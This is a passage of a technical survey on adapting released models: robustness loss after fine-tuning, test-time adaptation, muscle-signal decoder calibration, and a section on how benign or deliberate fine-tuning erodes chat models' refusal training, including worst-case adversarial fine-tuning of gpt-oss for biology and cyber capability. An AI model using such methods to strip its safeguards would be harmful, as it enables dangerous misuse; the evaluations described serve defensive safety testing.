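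Some of these losses may be easier to repair than they look. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mai and colleagues, which looked at users whose data covers only some of the classes. Accuracy on the missing classes fell mostly because the model's output scores were badly calibrated, and adjusting the scores afterwards recovered much of the lost accuracy. This could apply to the hard photographs, which cover 200 of the 1,000 classes, but it can't explain the collapse after fine-tuning on the validation images, which cover all 1,000.

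Nobody yet knows why fine-tuning reduces robustness. Early overfitting seems unlikely, because the LAION-2B and OpenAI models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model and still lost robustness early on. Hwang and colleagues froze one layer that had changed unusually much, but the mRI fell further, to −50.1. They also found that a fine-tuning dataset's distance from ImageNet-1K did not consistently predict accuracy on the other datasets, so a developer can't estimate the loss just from how unusual a user's images are.

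Other evidence favours large pretraining sets. Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), whom Hwang and colleagues also cite, found that more pretraining data improved robustness after fine-tuning on a different collection of tasks. The safer conclusion is that high accuracy at release isn't enough to determine which backbone will be best after fine-tuning, not that developers should choose small ones.

### Fine-tuning steps that preserve robustness

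Kumar and colleagues proposed one of several remedies from 2022, linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT). The user first trains only the last layer, then unfreezes the backbone and trains everything. A new last layer starts with random weights, so without the first step, its errors would alter the backbone before the layer had learned anything useful.

In ImageNet-RIB, LP-FT reduced the LAION-2B model's loss only from 38.1 to 37.1 points. The models in this test already had a last layer trained for ImageNet's classes, so LP-FT had little to correct. It may help more when users adapt a model to new classes.

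Wortsman and colleagues proposed two methods that average weights. In WiSE-FT, the user fine-tunes as usual and then mixes the result with the original:

> final weights = (1 − a) · released weights + a · fine-tuned weights

Setting a = 0 gives the released model, and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The user has to find the best value in between by testing. A model soup averages the weights of several trained models. Both methods produce a single model, so the result runs as fast as the original.

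Hwang and colleagues' soup contained four models: the released one, one with ordinary fine-tuning, and two whose training included a penalty for forgetting. One penalty, EWC, discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier training. The other, LwF, keeps the model's outputs on the new data close to those of the released model. With ImageNet-1K pretraining, the soup had the best mRI, +3.9, and its score was positive for all eight fine-tuning datasets. With LAION-2B pretraining, it reduced the loss to 17.9 points, compared with 21.6 for WiSE-FT.

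On the LAION-2B model, EWC alone lost 12.5 points, less than the soup. The soup probably did worse because it also included the plain and LwF models, which had lost 38.1 and 33.9 points. Users can avoid averaging in a badly damaged model by testing each one first.

Cautious methods are not always safe either. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the LAION-2B model lost 3.6 points in the main test. In a test without the prior ImageNet-1K training, a LAION-2B model ended up with an accuracy of about 1% after LoRA, which suggests that the training had gone wrong. ResNet-50, an older type of network, lost 11.2 points with linear probing and only 5.2 with plain fine-tuning. Linear probing also tends to give lower accuracy on the user's own data, which is usually what users adapt the model to improve.

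A developer can build much of this into the fine-tuning script that comes with a backbone. The script could use settings already tested on that backbone, train the last layer first, and offer to mix the fine-tuned weights with the released ones. A developer who holds the pretraining data could work out which weights EWC should protect and publish that list. Users who write their own scripts won't get any of this, which the developer can prevent only by offering fine-tuning solely as a service.

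### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers of chat models usually add a late stage of training that teaches the model to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. Most users have no reason to change this behaviour, but fine-tuning can weaken it anyway. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which two chat models gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers.

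To test how stable this result was, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from each collection, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored each model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

The share rose substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Even repeated tests of a single model gave different scores when its answers were sampled randomly. A developer who compares two backbones with one run each could easily mistake chance for a real difference.

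Fraser and colleagues then had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, and fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar answers rather than from training itself. But a user who wants to teach the model something new can't avoid unfamiliar answers.

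The study has two weaknesses. First, Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the versions without instruction tuning, so the models may have had less safety training to lose than a typical chat assistant. Second, answers that fulfilled a request were not always harmful. Llama sometimes answered a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text, and the average toxicity of its answers changed much less than Mistral's.

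Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples from one of five datasets, using three seeds, and also fully fine-tuned two of them. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

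The type of data strongly affected whether fine-tuning weakened refusal. Among the seven models in the main comparison, Alpaca weakened it in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and school maths problems did only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. But narrow tasks are not always safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 and Mistral became easier to misuse after training on the same maths problems, on sentiment labels and on code.

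The choice of backbone also mattered. The next table shows how often four of the models complied with harmful requests before and after LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or the coding instructions.

| Model | As released | After fine-tuning (range over nine runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% |

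Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen3-8B at release but was clearly less safe after each of these runs. Comparing only the released models would therefore have given the wrong ranking for safety after fine-tuning. Full retraining reduced safety more than LoRA did, with compliance of 54–84% for Llama and 41–71% for Qwen3-8B, but Llama was still the less safe of the two.

A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the two kinds of request apart from the released model's internal states. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, they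 kept a median of 38% of their original separation between the two kinds of request in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others.

This should make such a model easier to repair, because the distinction is still there. The finding also fits an explanation collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. *Unforgotten Safety*, by contrast, describes the problem as forgetting and adapts methods from the same family as EWC and LwF to prevent it. Those methods might still work even if forgetting isn't the cause, because they limit how far the model's behaviour moves. However, a probe shows only what information a model's states contain, not whether the model uses it.

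Screening their data gives users little protection. Toxicity filters catch openly harmful examples, but the examples in these experiments were harmless and would pass. The practical defence is to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, but a user who fine-tuned the model only to handle customer emails may not think to do this.

### Testing what a determined user could make of a model

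Some users will try to remove the safeguards deliberately. A developer that has published the weights can't stop them or take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two models. OpenAI withdrew a flawed update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and restored the previous version, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

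OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, but a determined attacker won't use that version. They acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch, and trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

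The released model scored zero on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, while the adapted copy did better than the human expert baseline. The released model's score therefore didn't show what a user could get from it by adapting it. The adapted copy still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, mainly because the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

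Wallace and colleagues compared the copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The adapted gpt-oss did one point better than o3 on a single biology test and worse on OpenAI's other tests. In biology, it was only marginally ahead of other open models. Those models had received no such training and would probably have scored higher with it, so the comparison if anything exaggerated what gpt-oss added. However, the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

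The evaluation organisation METR (2025) externally reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own tally adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth concerned the criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI said it had set in advance but did not disclose. Without these criteria, outsiders can check how capable the adapted model was but not how close it came to a High rating.

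METR also notes that the review did not consider a better-resourced company, such as a biology start-up, retraining the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishing the result for others to adapt further. A developer who tests only one round of adaptation could miss this risk.

Other developers have taken up the idea. The Apertus team, which develops an open multilingual model, makes versions of each release candidate that don't refuse requests, tests them, and gives outside evaluators access to them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that later training can remove refusals, so the test must measure what the model can do without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that developers should assess the range of variants users might create, up to the most capable. The framework is a joint project of the safety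 organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It also recommends releasing models in stages and gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested that model first, then more users got access, and the developer released the full weights last.

If a test shows that users could make something dangerous, the developer's most durable option is probably to change the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later learning hazardous capabilities as safeguards added after pretraining did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, probably from the same experiment, and warns that filtering may also reduce useful abilities. Users can't easily restore knowledge the backbone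 never had, just as they can't easily recover what a missing sensor would have measured, but in this case the developer intends the limitation.

Filtering pretraining data doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so take substantial resources.

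### What to test before choosing a backbone

A developer who is comparing backbones should adapt each one as users would, and then choose the backbone B that solves

> max over B, min over simulated users u: accuracy of (B adapted to u's data) in u's later conditions

The simulated users should differ in how they train as well as in their data. In the first ImageNet-RIB table, the LAION-2B model is the best choice, at 59.5%, if every user does linear probing. If the developer can't control the method, the ImageNet-21K model is a better choice, because its lowest result across the three methods is 52.3%, compared with 23.4% for the LAION-2B model. These figures are averages over datasets, so a real test should also check the worst result on any single dataset. It should also include the AdamW settings, which might change the ranking again.

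Small datasets deserve particular attention because the large contrastive models failed on them. A developer who expects users to have 20 images per class should test with 20, even if thousands are available in-house. Each simulated user also needs test data from conditions outside the fine-tuning set, such as a later season or a second site. Otherwise, a model like the one that scored 99.9% on its own training images would get a misleadingly high score.

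One run per backbone is not enough. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the three seeds for one model and dataset differed by up to 26 points in harmful compliance. For 4 of the 40 combinations, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. Three to five seeds per combination would show whether two backbones differ by more than the variation between seeds, and most developers can afford this with LoRA and 1,600 examples per run.

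For a language model, the same runs can include a safety test with little extra work. The test should include general instruction data, which did the most damage, and a few narrow tasks like those customers are likely to bring. If the weights will be public, the developer also needs a worst-case test with a stated budget and a threshold set in advance, preferably one that outsiders can see.

Users also need the results of these experiments. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card on which developers report whether they tested for a loss of safety after changing a model, and warn that safety properties don't automatically carry over to adapted versions. Adding the fine-tuning settings used in those tests would help, since a user with a different optimiser may get a very different model.

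## Experiments on models that adapt themselves in use

A user who fine-tunes a model can check the result against labelled data, but test-time adaptation has no labels, so the developer has to choose both the weights and the update rule before release.

### How a model updates itself without labels

The simplest method changes only the model's normalisation statistics. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x:

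> output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and shift learned in training. A released model normally keeps the μ and σ of its training data. The adaptive version recalculates them from the current batch, the group of inputs the model processes together.

Suppose one signal is 12 for dogs and 8 for cars, so that μ = 10 and σ = 2 in a balanced training set. After normalisation, before γ and β, dogs are at +1 and cars at −1. In dim light, the signal halves to 6 and 4. Normalising with the old statistics gives −2 and −3, so dogs now look like cars. A balanced batch of dim images has μ = 5 and σ = 1, which brings the values back to +1 and −1. But if the batch contains only dogs, μ is 6, and their normalised signal drops to about 0.

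Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step. Tent recalculates the statistics and then adjusts γ and β, less than 1% of the model's weights, to make predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

> H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The model first makes its predictions for a batch, then takes one gradient step that lowers their average entropy, so the update affects only the next batch.

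Tent adapts a model during use by making its predictions more confident, which can work because confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, Tent had an error of 44.0%. Recalculating the normalization statistics alone gave 49.9%, and a model trained on adversarial noise had 50.2%.

But lower entropy doesn't guarantee a better model. Suppose a model tells dogs from cats, and a batch contains three pictures of cats. The model gets two wrong and the third narrowly right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the only adjustable weight be a shift added to all three scores, and let the step size be 1.

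| | At first | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", images 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Probability of "dog", image 3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The two wrong answers became more confident, and the shared shift made the third answer wrong as well. If all three pictures had shown dogs, the numbers would have been the same, and those two steps would have corrected the only mistake. Tent therefore depends on the confident answers being mostly right.

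Wang and colleagues found that adapting a digit classifier with Tent can either reduce or increase its error. For a model trained on photographs of house numbers, one pass of Tent reduced the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. For a model trained on handwritten digits, Tent raised the error on photographs of house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Skipping unreliable inputs removes some of the risk. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes EATA, a successor to Tent based on the finding that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. EATA skips inputs whose entropy is above a limit, often 40% of the maximum, and inputs whose predictions resemble those of inputs it has already used. Like EWC, it also penalises changes to important weights. In the cat example, the limit would be 0.28, so EATA would skip all three images. But a wrong answer given with 97% confidence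 has an entropy of only 0.13 and would pass the entropy filter.

Test-time training replaces entropy with an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the model predict the angle. Their network's early layers feed two branches, one for the main task and one for rotation. The developer trains both branches together before release. In use, the model takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task with copies of a new image, classifies the image with the updated shared layers, and discards the update. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the update.

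Sun and colleagues also tested the method on frames from real videos. Across seven classes, a model trained on both tasks but fixed in use was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% with test-time training and 45.4% with the online version. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships but didn't change on aeroplanes, perhaps because a photographed aeroplane can point in almost any direction. The developer has to find an auxiliary task that suits the product. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses image reconstruction instead of rotation.

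### What the developer has to build in

| Method | What the release must contain | What it needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated statistics | Batch normalisation layers | Batches with a good mix of inputs |
| Tent | Normalisation layers with an adjustable scale and shift | The same, plus computing power for gradients |
| EATA | The same as Tent, plus a record of which weights matter most | Entropy and similarity limits that suit the task |
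| Test-time training | An auxiliary branch trained with the main task | Gradient steps for every image |
| Resets | A copy of the released weights | A rule for when to reset |

Tent was attractive because it works on models whose developers never planned for adaptation. Test-time training doesn't work on these models because it needs an auxiliary branch, which a user without the training data can't easily add later.

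The type of normalisation also matters. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), compares methods on real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The model, SegFormer, labels every pixel and uses layer normalisation, which takes its statistics from a single input rather than a batch. It scored 56.7 without adaptation, 55.3 with the batch-statistics method and 54.2 with Tent. The survey concludes that methods centred on batch normalisation fail on transformers whatever the benchmark.

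That conclusion seems too broad for methods that minimise entropy, because layer normalisation also has a scale and a shift. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested ROID, an entropy-based method, on ViT-B/16, an image transformer that uses layer normalisation. Accuracy on their easiest stream of corrupted images rose from 54.9% to 60.9%. A developer who ships a transformer shouldn't rely on recalculated statistics, but can still test whether gradient updates help.

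### Gains and losses in 75 conditions

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (August 2026) examined the individual results behind the averages that most studies report. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to small photographs in ten classes. In each of the 75 conditions, a fresh copy of the same model processed 10,000 images in batches of 200. Average accuracy rose by 13.29 percentage points with Tent, 12.25 with their version of EATA, and 12.17 with recalculated statistics alone.

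| Severity | Unadapted | Statistics alone | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the statistics, which need no gradients. Tent had the highest average of the three methods at every severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against ranking the methods because the confidence intervals for their gains overlap, but those intervals mainly reflect differences between conditions, which affect all three methods alike. Comparing the methods directly within each condition would be a better test.

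The gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest for weather effects, at about 5. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%.

Tent did worse than the unadapted model in six conditions, and the other two methods each did worse in seven. All of these conditions were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the released model was already right at least 90% of the time. With the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points and adapting the statistics alone lost 0.79. Statistics estimated from 200 images are probably slightly less accurate than those from the full training set, and there was little shift to correct in these conditions.

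These losses are small, but mild conditions may be the most common in use. The study's average weights all 75 conditions equally, but no real camera would be exposed to them equally often. If a camera were exposed only to the mildest brightness change and typical corruption of the highest severity, Tent would improve its overall accuracy when the severe corruption affected more than about 4% of the images. The share would probably be higher than that for many outdoor cameras, but it might not be for an indoor scanner.

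EATA's accuracy differed from that of statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points in this study, probably because of its filter's similarity limit. The filter skipped an image if the cosine similarity between the model's predicted probabilities for it and the running average of earlier predictions was above 0.05 (1 means identical proportions, 0 means no overlap). With ten classes and a balanced average, the similarity is always at least about 0.32, so the filter would skip nearly every image. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, so some images would pass.

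Maharana and colleagues list an error of 17.8% for EATA on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 20.7% for Tent and 20.4% for statistics alone. Filtering can therefore help, but a developer who copies its settings from another task may switch off most of the adaptation without noticing.

Batch size affected Tent differently from the other methods. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested six corruptions at two severities. Accuracy with statistics alone rose steadily, from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.6% with batches of 512. Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% at 128, then fell to 84.8% at 512. This may be because larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates, since 10,000 images provide about 310 updates in batches of 32 and only 20 in batches of 512. That explanation is a guess, because the study didn't vary the number of updates separately. In a product, memory and response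 time often determine the batch size.

### When consecutive inputs look alike

The batches in these tests mixed images from all the classes. A camera pointed at one dog for ten seconds produces a batch of only dogs, as in the normalisation example, and recalculating the statistics on that batch erases the signal the model needs.

Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, measured the effect with object tracks, series of video frames that each follow one object. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 images of 23,000 objects in 21 classes, with the usual artificial corruptions added. The table gives error rates at the highest corruption severity. SHOT-IM favours predictions that are individually confident but varied across the batch, and RoTTA adapts on a stored set of recent examples that it keeps balanced across classes.

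| Method | One frame per object, shuffled | Whole tracks, random order | Whole tracks, similar objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 62.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Tent | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

Random guessing among 21 classes would give an error of about 95%, so Tent and SHOT-IM were nearly useless on whole tracks. SHOT-IM was the best method on shuffled frames, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it. Alhuwaider and colleagues also searched for each method's best settings, which a user without labels couldn't do.

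A fixed model's error doesn't depend on the order of the images, so its error on whole tracks is probably also near 62%. If so, even RoTTA did worse than the fixed model when similar objects arrived together, as they might in front of a surveillance camera.

RoTTA's memory starts empty, and classes that appear late are missing from it for a long time. Alhuwaider and colleagues filled the memory in advance with synthetic images, made by altering random noise until the model assigned it to a chosen class. A developer could do this before release without storing anyone's photographs. With this memory, SHOT-IM's error on tracks in random order fell to 48.9%. In the hardest setting, RoTTA's error fell only from 79.3% to 75.5%, which is probably still higher than the unadapted model's.

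Some devices process one image at a time, so they have no batch to average over. Layer normalisation avoids this problem, but the entropy step can still give erratic results. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO, a refinement of Tent, five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so a device couldn't have used entropy to pick the best result.

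Their remedy is to adapt several sets of normalisation weights at once, push them to differ from one another, and average the resulting predictions. This improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points with single images, a modest gain for a device that must then update and run several versions of the model.

### Time limits

Benchmarks usually send the next batch only after a method has finished its update. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, dropped this condition in more than 750 evaluations across several datasets, models and types of hardware. The main test ran nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 time limits, which gave 240 combinations of corruption and limit. Some limits were hard deadlines, where batches arrived at fixed intervals and the model lost any it was too busy to process. Others reduced the value of an answer the longer a user waited, or capped the total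 time for adaptation, after which the model stopped changing.

Without a time limit, a method called CMF was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it was the most accurate in only 29 of the 240 combinations, and in 79 it was less accurate than the unadapted model. The table shows the results when a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, which gave the unadapted model just enough time to process each batch.

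| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy counting lost batches as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Statistics alone | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

When batches arrived a quarter as often, the methods ranked almost the same as without a limit. Nearly all the extra time comes after the prediction, so a device can update itself in the pauses between batches, unless it runs at full load. The best method also varied with the hardware, partly because gradient methods run less efficiently on ordinary processors than on graphics cards. Developers should therefore time the candidate methods on the device they plan to ship.

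With a time budget of one second for adaptation, the gradient methods had to stop after at most a few dozen of the 781 batches. Five of the six then fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is random guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had replaced the training statistics with running averages that were based on too little data to be usable. The sixth, SHOT-IM, had kept the training statistics and stayed at 32.2%. Switching adaptation off is therefore not safe by default. The developer has to store the original statistics in the device and test how the model behaves once adaptation stops.

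### Long streams and forgetting

Small errors can add up when a model never stops adapting. Each update relies on the model's own predictions, so one bad update makes the next more likely. The model can also lose abilities it had at release. On CIFAR-10-C, Maharana and colleagues report an error of 20.7% for the adaptation method Tent after one round of the 15 corruptions, against 43.5% for the unadapted model. After ten rounds without a reset, Tent's error can exceed 50%, which is higher than the unadapted model's.

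Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such decline. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned later in their stream. But their stream had only 256 batches, while ten full rounds take 7,500 batches of 200 images. A developer who runs a short stability test could easily miss the problem.

Later methods try to limit the damage by keeping the model close to its released version. CoTTA resets a random selection of weights to their released values after each update, and its error stays steady over repeated rounds. It also keeps two copies of the network, one of which changes slowly and guides the other, so it needs about twice the memory.

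A full reset is simpler. The device stores the released weights and goes back to them at fixed intervals. Lim and colleagues compared this with a more selective rule on long streams in which one corruption gradually fades into the next. The rule watches for collapse, the state in which a model gives nearly every input one of a few classes. It averages the model's raw outputs over a batch, converts them to probabilities p_c, and computes

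> C = Σ p_c · log p_c

C is high when the predictions concentrate on few classes. If C rises above its running average, the device resets the layers nearest the output, and the further C has risen, the more layers it resets. The earlier layers keep what they have learned.

The table shows accuracy for ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changing important weights, and for two unadapted backbones.

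| Model | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unadapted | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, ETA without resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ETA with full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50, ETA with selective resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ViT-B/16, unadapted | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |

Resets mattered more than most refinements of the update rule. On the hard stream, half of the 14 adaptive methods that Lim and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 ended below 1.3%, the accuracy of the unadapted model. More surprisingly, ViT-B/16 without any adaptation (last row) did about as well as ResNet-50 with selective resets. A developer who can use a stronger backbone may therefore gain as much from it as from a good update rule, with no risk of collapse. The two can also be combined, and ROID with selective resets raised ViT-B/16's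 accuracy to 61.5%, 53.6% and 28.1%.

Resets at fixed intervals work less well when conditions change at irregular times. In a hard stream whose corruptions lasted for random periods, full resets lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%. The selective rule sometimes resets a healthy model, because it doesn't distinguish a model that is collapsing from one whose camera images really do show only dogs. In one test, making these false alarms more frequent improved accuracy, which suggests that an unnecessary reset usually does little harm.

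Lim and colleagues tuned the rule on a small part of one held-out stream and used the same settings for every dataset. This is encouraging for a developer, who also has to fix the settings before seeing the users' data. A device could also store a few hundred labelled images and test itself on them from time to time. That would show whether the model had forgotten the original conditions, but not whether it was making mistakes under the current ones.

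### How close the tests come to real use

Nearly all these results come from tests on clean photographs that researchers corrupted by computer. The usual benchmarks repeat the same 15 corruptions, often in a fixed order and at the highest severity, and every test image belongs to a class the model already knows. They test only covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct labels stay the same. Under concept shift, when the correct label for a given image changes, making the model more confident in its old answers can do harm. None of these tests includes inputs chosen to corrupt the model.

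The gains were smaller on real images. Test-time training added about 3 points on video frames. On the driving scenes, the best method in the survey raised the score from 56.7 to 62.2, and from 40.3 to 45.5 at night. These scores aren't directly comparable with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but they give a developer little reason to expect gains of 13 points in a product.

The streams are also short compared with what a device would process in use. Lim and colleagues plot accuracy over as many as 110,000 batches, which is very long for this field. At 64 images per batch, that is about 7 million images, which a camera running at 30 frames a second would process in less than three days.

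## Experiments on personalising a shared model to one person

Devices that read muscle signals depend on calibration by the wearer. Someone who puts on a new wristband can supply labelled data in minutes by making each gesture when prompted, whereas a camera that adapts itself in use has no labels to learn from. These devices fit the two-stage problem closely because the manufacturer fixes the electrodes and the shared decoder, but every wearer's arm is different.

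A contracting muscle produces small electrical pulses. Surface electromyography (sEMG) records the sum of many pulses through electrodes on the skin. A decoder, usually a neural network, then turns a short stretch of the recording into a gesture, a letter or a word. The same pinch produces a different recording in each person because anatomy, electrode position and movement habits vary.

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband from Meta with 16 recording channels. The team trained a separate gesture decoder for each of 100 people. For 98 of them, the decoder trained on their own data did better than every decoder trained on someone else's. The team also found no obvious groups of similar people, so a manufacturer probably couldn't ship a handful of decoders and let each buyer pick the closest.

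### More training people or more calibration

The alternative is one decoder trained on many people. To test it, researchers leave some people out of training altogether and measure the error on them. In Meta's handwriting task, people held their fingers as if around a pen and "wrote" without one. For the largest decoder, the character error rate (wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the text) on left-out people roughly followed

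> error (%) = 2.1 + 26.1 · N^(−0.36)

where N is the number of training people in hundreds. This gives 28% with 100 people, 13.5% with 1,000 and 7.9% with 6,527.

The team then fine-tuned all the decoder's weights for each of 40 people left out of its training. Twenty minutes of a person's own data cut the median error by 16%, even for a decoder trained on 6,400 other people. By the formula above, getting the same cut without personal data would take training the decoder on about twice as many people.

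The gains were uneven. With the decoder trained on 6,527 people, calibration helped 88% of users, but the median improvement for an individual was only about 8%. The people for whom the shared decoder worked worst gained the most, while some who already had low error rates got slightly worse results. Stopping the fine-tuning early reduced these declines, but deciding when to stop required extra labelled data.

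A minute of the user's own data improves a decoder far more than a minute of someone else's. For a decoder trained on 25 people, 20 minutes from the user helped as much as 14,000 more minutes from other people. For one trained on 200 people, another 14,000 minutes from other people helped only about as much as one minute from the user. Calibration data rarely helps anyone except the person who recorded it. When Kaifosh and Reardon tried one person's calibrated decoder on another, it beat the shared decoder in only 7% of pairs, so a device that two people share needs a separate model for each.

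A manufacturer can compare the recording time needed from more recruits with the time needed for every buyer to calibrate. The 25 people supplied 76 minutes each on average. At that rate, another 6,400 people would record about 486,000 minutes, roughly as much as 24,000 buyers recording 20 minutes each. With more than about 24,000 buyers, recruiting takes less recording time in total, although the manufacturer has to pay for it. The manufacturer could then ask for calibration only from buyers for whom the shared model works poorly.

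### Calibrating with a few repetitions

People may have to recalibrate a prosthetic hand whenever they put it on, so twenty minutes is a long time for calibration. In *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) compared four ways of using one to five labelled repetitions of each gesture. They used three public databases, each with more than 40 gestures: DB1 (27 people, 10 electrodes), DB2 (40 people, 12 electrodes) and DB5 (10 people, 16 electrodes). For each person, they trained a shared encoder on everyone else in the same database and then calibrated it to that person.

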